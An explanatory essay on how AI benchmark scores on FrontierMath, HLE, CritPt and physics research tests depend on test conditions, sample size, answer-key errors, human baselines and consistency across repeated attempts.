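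Search tools can change what a question tests. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are private and mathematicians look up papers too. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint.

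A model can fail a problem it could have solved if it runs out of tokens. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath, because they were increasingly running out. It then re-ran some recent, high-performing models. A chart that mixed results from before and after the change would show a jump caused partly by the larger token budget.

Users of most leading models can also choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for one model at five effort settings on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks that include HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2:

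| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to max adds 14 points. Artificial Analysis found a larger gain for Claude Opus 5.5, from 35 to 58, at ten times the cost per task. Opus 5.5 scores 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro at low effort but 12 points above it at max.

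More effort doesn't always raise scores. On the original CritPt, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7% on extra-high effort and 35.4% on max, a difference far too small to be meaningful on 70 problems. OpenAI reports the highest score each model reached at any effort setting, which favours lucky runs. If a model were equally good at five settings, took a 41-problem test once at each, and varied from run to run as much as GPT-5 did, its best score would be about 4 points above its average.

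Some models refuse to answer questions that their safety filters flag. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that a tester who ran Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis used the fallback, which took over on roughly 8% of tasks. With Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output. The resulting scores reflect what a customer would get, but they measure the combined performance of more than one model.

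Technical failures can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems never completed because of errors in Google's interface, even after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model solved nine problems and scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved those three as well.

### OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11%

The best-known dispute over test conditions dates from early 2025. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI tested the public version of the same model and got 11%.

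Chance can't explain the gap between the two scores. OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI a later set of 290, so the standard errors are about 3.5 and 1.8 points. The scores differ by more than five times their combined standard error.

Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold (the software that runs the model and its tools), let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. The difference in problems can't explain the whole gap if OpenAI's 180 problems are all among the later 290. Epoch AI's 11% amounts to about 32 solved problems, so even if all of them were in OpenAI's set, the score on that set would be 18%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than its users could. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but only the lower one reflected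 the performance available to users.

OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made the gap look more suspicious. It had paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know the details. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement. It acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors, but said it was free to test any company's models and publish the results.

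A developer with this kind of access can benefit even without training on the answers. It can see which areas of mathematics the problems cover and measure whether a change in training helps. Rival companies had neither advantage.

The withheld solutions make it possible to look for an effect. By early 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups were:

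| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Access to solutions should raise the scores in the first column. Those scores are higher in Tiers 1–3 but lower in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The 30-point gap in Tier 4 is the difference between 7 of 28 problems and 11 of 20, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. These results rule out a very large advantage from having the solutions but not a moderate one, because with only 53 solutions withheld in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. They also can't show whether seeing the Tiers 1–3 problems helped, since OpenAI had all of those.

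### Which tests still separate the best models

These were the leading scores on four tests in September and October 2026. The FrontierMath figures come from OpenAI, and its 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 agrees with the 88% that Epoch AI had published in June. The others come from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Questions | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, original version | 2,158 without images | Claude Fable 5.1 59.1%, Claude Fable 5 55.5% |
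| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 60% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | GPT-6 Astra 72%, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% |

Newer models have since scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on both HLE-Diamond and the CritPt v2 hard subset.

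FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearly saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of its 41 problems (97.6%), and Fable 5.1 solved 36 (87.8%). Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable solved, the models would differ on only four problems, all in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight, so a 10-point lead on this test isn't good evidence that Astra is better. Its lead over Claude Opus 5, which solved 30, is convincing. *AI in math* describes a harder test that Epoch AI has started, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. No model will saturate it soon by remembering solutions, but with 68 problems its standard error can still reach 6 points.

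GPQA Diamond has the same problem at high scores. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198.

Scores on CritPt v2's hard subset still have room to rise, but the subset has too few challenges to confirm small leads. GPT-6 Astra's 3-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol amounts to about one challenge. Confirming a lead that small would take roughly 850 challenges, if the two models had different results on 20% of them. Even the 11-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be chance. That gap also looks wider because the subset leaves out the 30 easiest challenges. If both models reliably solve those too, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The lead would shrink to 6 points, but it would still rest on the same four or so extra challenges solved. The subset does separate these models from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 45%.

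HLE-Diamond is the best of these tests for telling the leading models apart. If Opus 5.5's and GPT-6 Astra's results were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on about 45% of the questions, and a 4-point lead would fall just short of statistical significance. But models tend to fail the same questions, which lowers that share, and the lead becomes significant once the share drops below about 42%. Opus 5.5's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is significant in either case.

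The original HLE is also large enough to separate models, despite errors in its answer key. With tools, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Fable 5 at 63.8%, Opus 5 at 63.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. The three Claude models are too close to rank, but Astra is well behind them, even though it comes first on FrontierMath Tier 4. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) found a similar split by pooling many benchmarks, which reduces the effect of any single small test. Astra set a record of 170 on the paper's mathematics scale, but on its software engineering scale Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

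## What a high score says about reasoning, reliability and research

A benchmark score counts correct final answers. A model with a high score may have reached some of those answers through faulty reasoning, and it may get the same questions wrong on another attempt. The score also doesn't show how the model compares with people, or whether it could do the research that the questions come from.

### Correct answers with faulty arguments

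Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined models' full solutions to HLE physics questions to find out how often a correct answer comes with bad reasoning. They selected 99 text-only questions that had open answers and needed several steps of physical reasoning. They used nine to develop their marking scheme and dropped 11 faulty ones, leaving 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 once, in numbered steps. The researchers marked the final answer in each of the 237 solutions and separately looked for the first false step.

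Of the models' 154 solutions with correct final answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the mistake did not affect the final answer. Eight of these mistakes were in a line of reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra.

In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question asked how many of a system's eigenvalues lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the nonzero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, then counted the zero eigenvalue and one such pair, for a total of three. The two values in that pair actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three was correct.

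Only 1.3% of the correct answers therefore depended on an invalid argument, and the true rate is probably below 5% even allowing for the small sample. This is good evidence that a correct open answer to a multi-step physics question usually reflects real reasoning. The rate would probably be higher on multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option by elimination.

The definition of an error was fairly lenient, however. Plausible but unsupported claims and missing proofs didn't count as errors, so some of the 130 "sound" solutions may have gaps that a journal referee wouldn't accept. The markers also knew the reference answers, which could have made them less suspicious of solutions that ended correctly. Physicists marked 174 of the solutions, and AI models marked all of them. The two sets of marks agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the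 lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases in which a solution had a false step but a correct answer.

### Why models can't simply grade the arguments

A benchmark could grade reasoning as well as answers, but it would need a grader that can find mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the 237 solutions. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. Without the reference answer, the models averaged 0.64, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.84.

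Giving the checkers the correct answer raised their average to 0.80, but a program that ignored the reasoning and only compared final answers would have scored 0.89, because 83 of the 107 faulty solutions ended in a wrong answer. Having the correct answer did not measurably help the checkers with the other 24, which contained a false step but ended in the correct answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the checkers that those answers were correct. The checkers flagged far fewer of the solutions than when they had the true answer, and fewer than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had located the exact first error without help. In 98 of those cases, the checker passed the solution after being told that the wrong answer was correct.

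An incorrect answer key can have this effect in ordinary use, because Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of HLE's 99 reference answers to be incorrect or unphysical. They used corrected answers in their study. They also dropped 11 questions for other faults, such as having several defensible answers, and at most two of these were among the 16. One dropped question, about metal fatigue, needs an upper limit on the number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

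At least 25 of the 99 questions were therefore defective. Ansari and colleagues rejected a much larger share of HLE's physics questions, 86 of 202, even though they examined only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The two samples differ because Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice and factual-recall questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Ansari and colleagues also applied a stricter standard for well-posed questions.

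### The MIT contest and "human level"

In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to find out how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions and could use the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Seven of the questions were general, and 16 were advanced ones in fields chosen to suit the participants, such as topology and number theory. Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini at medium effort, then the leading model on the benchmark:

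| | Contest score | Adjusted to FrontierMath's mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% |
| Questions that at least one team solved | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 22% | About 37% |

o4-mini solved five questions, less than one more than the average team. The eight teams together solved eight, including all five of o4-mini's. Someone who takes the average team as the human standard would say that the model had reached human level, and someone who takes the combined result would say that it had not.

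Neither standard is quite fair. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score is like pass@8 for people, whereas o4-mini had one attempt. Epoch AI estimated the fairest human score at 20–30% on the contest questions and, after adjustment, 30–50% on the full benchmark. The adjusted estimate is doubtful because the same method gives o4-mini 37%, but the model actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier contest questions may have been unusually easy for their level, which would explain the gap.

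The human standard also depends on the time allowed. With five members, a team had about an hour of one person's time per question, while FrontierMath's makers say a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The human standard would have been higher if each team had a week, and lower if it had 20 minutes per question.

The contest also took place before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath. If the 23 questions contained errors at the same rate as Tiers 1–3 as a whole, about ten were faulty, and the teams' combined score of eight questions, or 35%, would greatly understate how well they did. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, well above any of the human figures, but people might also have scored higher on the corrected questions.

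### Right once or right every time

A model can also score well without being dependable. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 79% of its attempts and solved 91% of the questions at least once in four tries. About 60% of its failed attempts were on questions it answered correctly in another try, and the rest were on the 9% it never solved.

Researchers measure this kind of consistency with passᵏ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all k attempts. In the first section's four-question example, where pass@4 was 75%, the model solved only Q1 every time, so its pass⁴ was 25%.

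*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter standard to easy questions. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

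The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to succeed every time, across repeated runs and all the versions in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some drop is inevitable, because if each attempt independently has a 97% chance of success, four in a row will all succeed only 89% of the time. A job with 20 such steps has a 54% chance of being completed without an error.

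The stricter measure also separates models that otherwise score almost the same. Twelve representative models all scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Like HLE's filter, this selects for prompts that are difficult for models. The results are more useful as evidence that models with high average accuracy can still be unreliable than as an estimate of how unreliable they are in normal use.

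Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Scores on leaderboards for expert-level benchmarks often don't reflect this weakness. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs only the text-only questions in HLE.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Expert-level questions are meant to resemble specialists' work, so that work is the most relevant comparison. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked theoretical physicists for research problems with unpublished answers. They collected 50, on topics from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity, and estimate that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They didn't reject problems that models could solve, so filtering for difficulty didn't distort their results.

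Some problems came from the physicists' private notes. More often, the contributor changed something in a recently published calculation. For example, one problem takes a paper about black strings (extended relatives of black holes) in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. The solver has to find the right paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, correctly handling the points where they become singular. One of the physicists who wrote that paper needed about a day to solve the problem.

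Chandra and colleagues converted formulas into numbers so that they wouldn't need an LLM judge. Each model worked alone through a coding agent, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
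| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's answers cost about $2.30 each. Web search made little difference, even though many problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have memorised much of the literature. Each model had only one run per condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from 89% to almost 100%.

The weaker models sometimes knew the relevant physics but didn't check that it applied. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On an HLE question about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points in all four attempts, although the fragments can land at different times.

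*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra initially scored lower, at nearly 90%. When the researchers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its reply attributed the mistakes to those solutions. The physicists checked the solutions, found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

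So about five of the 50 solutions were wrong, even though specialists had worked out the problems themselves. This check would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with a contributor.

The only problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The problem relies partly on wordplay. Suvrat Raju, one of the benchmark's coordinators, told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version because the contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

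### From calculations to research

TheoPhysEval supports the view that closed-ended benchmarks have understated what models can do. Chandra and colleagues consider its problems more advanced on average than CritPt's, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% fits the corrected CritPt scores of almost 90% much better than the original scores of about 32%.

Benchmarks also have a maximum score, so they can't show how far a model's ability exceeds their questions. AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures that are much harder than anything in FrontierMath's original tiers. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. A computer checked the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code, according to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In October,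 it released more than 700 AI-written papers that solve over 300 important open problems, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) on the technology site 虎嗅网.

Models have made less progress on open problems in physics. Ansari and colleagues tried several with GPT-based agents like those that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures, but the agents didn't fully solve any. The trial was informal, and the physics problems may have been harder. AI has had some successes elsewhere in physics. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic says Claude solved an open problem about black holes, and OpenAI says it has settled half of the Yang–Mills existence problem, although critics call that result overstated. 虎嗅网 also notes that AI has not yet led a major discovery in physics.

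One possible reason is that a mathematical conjecture, like a benchmark question, is already stated precisely, and a computer can check the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was extraordinarily difficult, but nobody had to decide what the question was. In physics, much of the work comes before there is a precise question. Sous gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. Calculating the motion of so many interacting electrons directly was impossible, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their joint quantum state that had the right symmetry, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

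Judging a result can be just as hard. A model might produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity, but 虎嗅网 points out that the machines needed to test it are far beyond current technology. TheoPhysEval avoids this difficulty by including only problems with known answers.

When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist can switch to a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues think agents seldom do this well. They also think that agents, when asked to propose new problems, concentrate on details that people find dull. Sous adds that during a long project agents drift, forget results they have already established and struggle to find the next useful step. These are the impressions of physicists who use the models heavily, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify theirs.

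*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to research. In 63 problems, a model must derive a published result. In another 43, it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Five models solved 49% to 68% of the derivations and, without access to outside material, 19% to 74% of the changed problems. Tools helped four of the models solve more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

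Even in PHYRD, the model works on a question that someone else has chosen, so the benchmark can't test the claim that agents are bad at choosing problems. To test that, physicists could rate research questions from agents and from colleagues without knowing the source of each, then check a few years later which questions had led to useful results.
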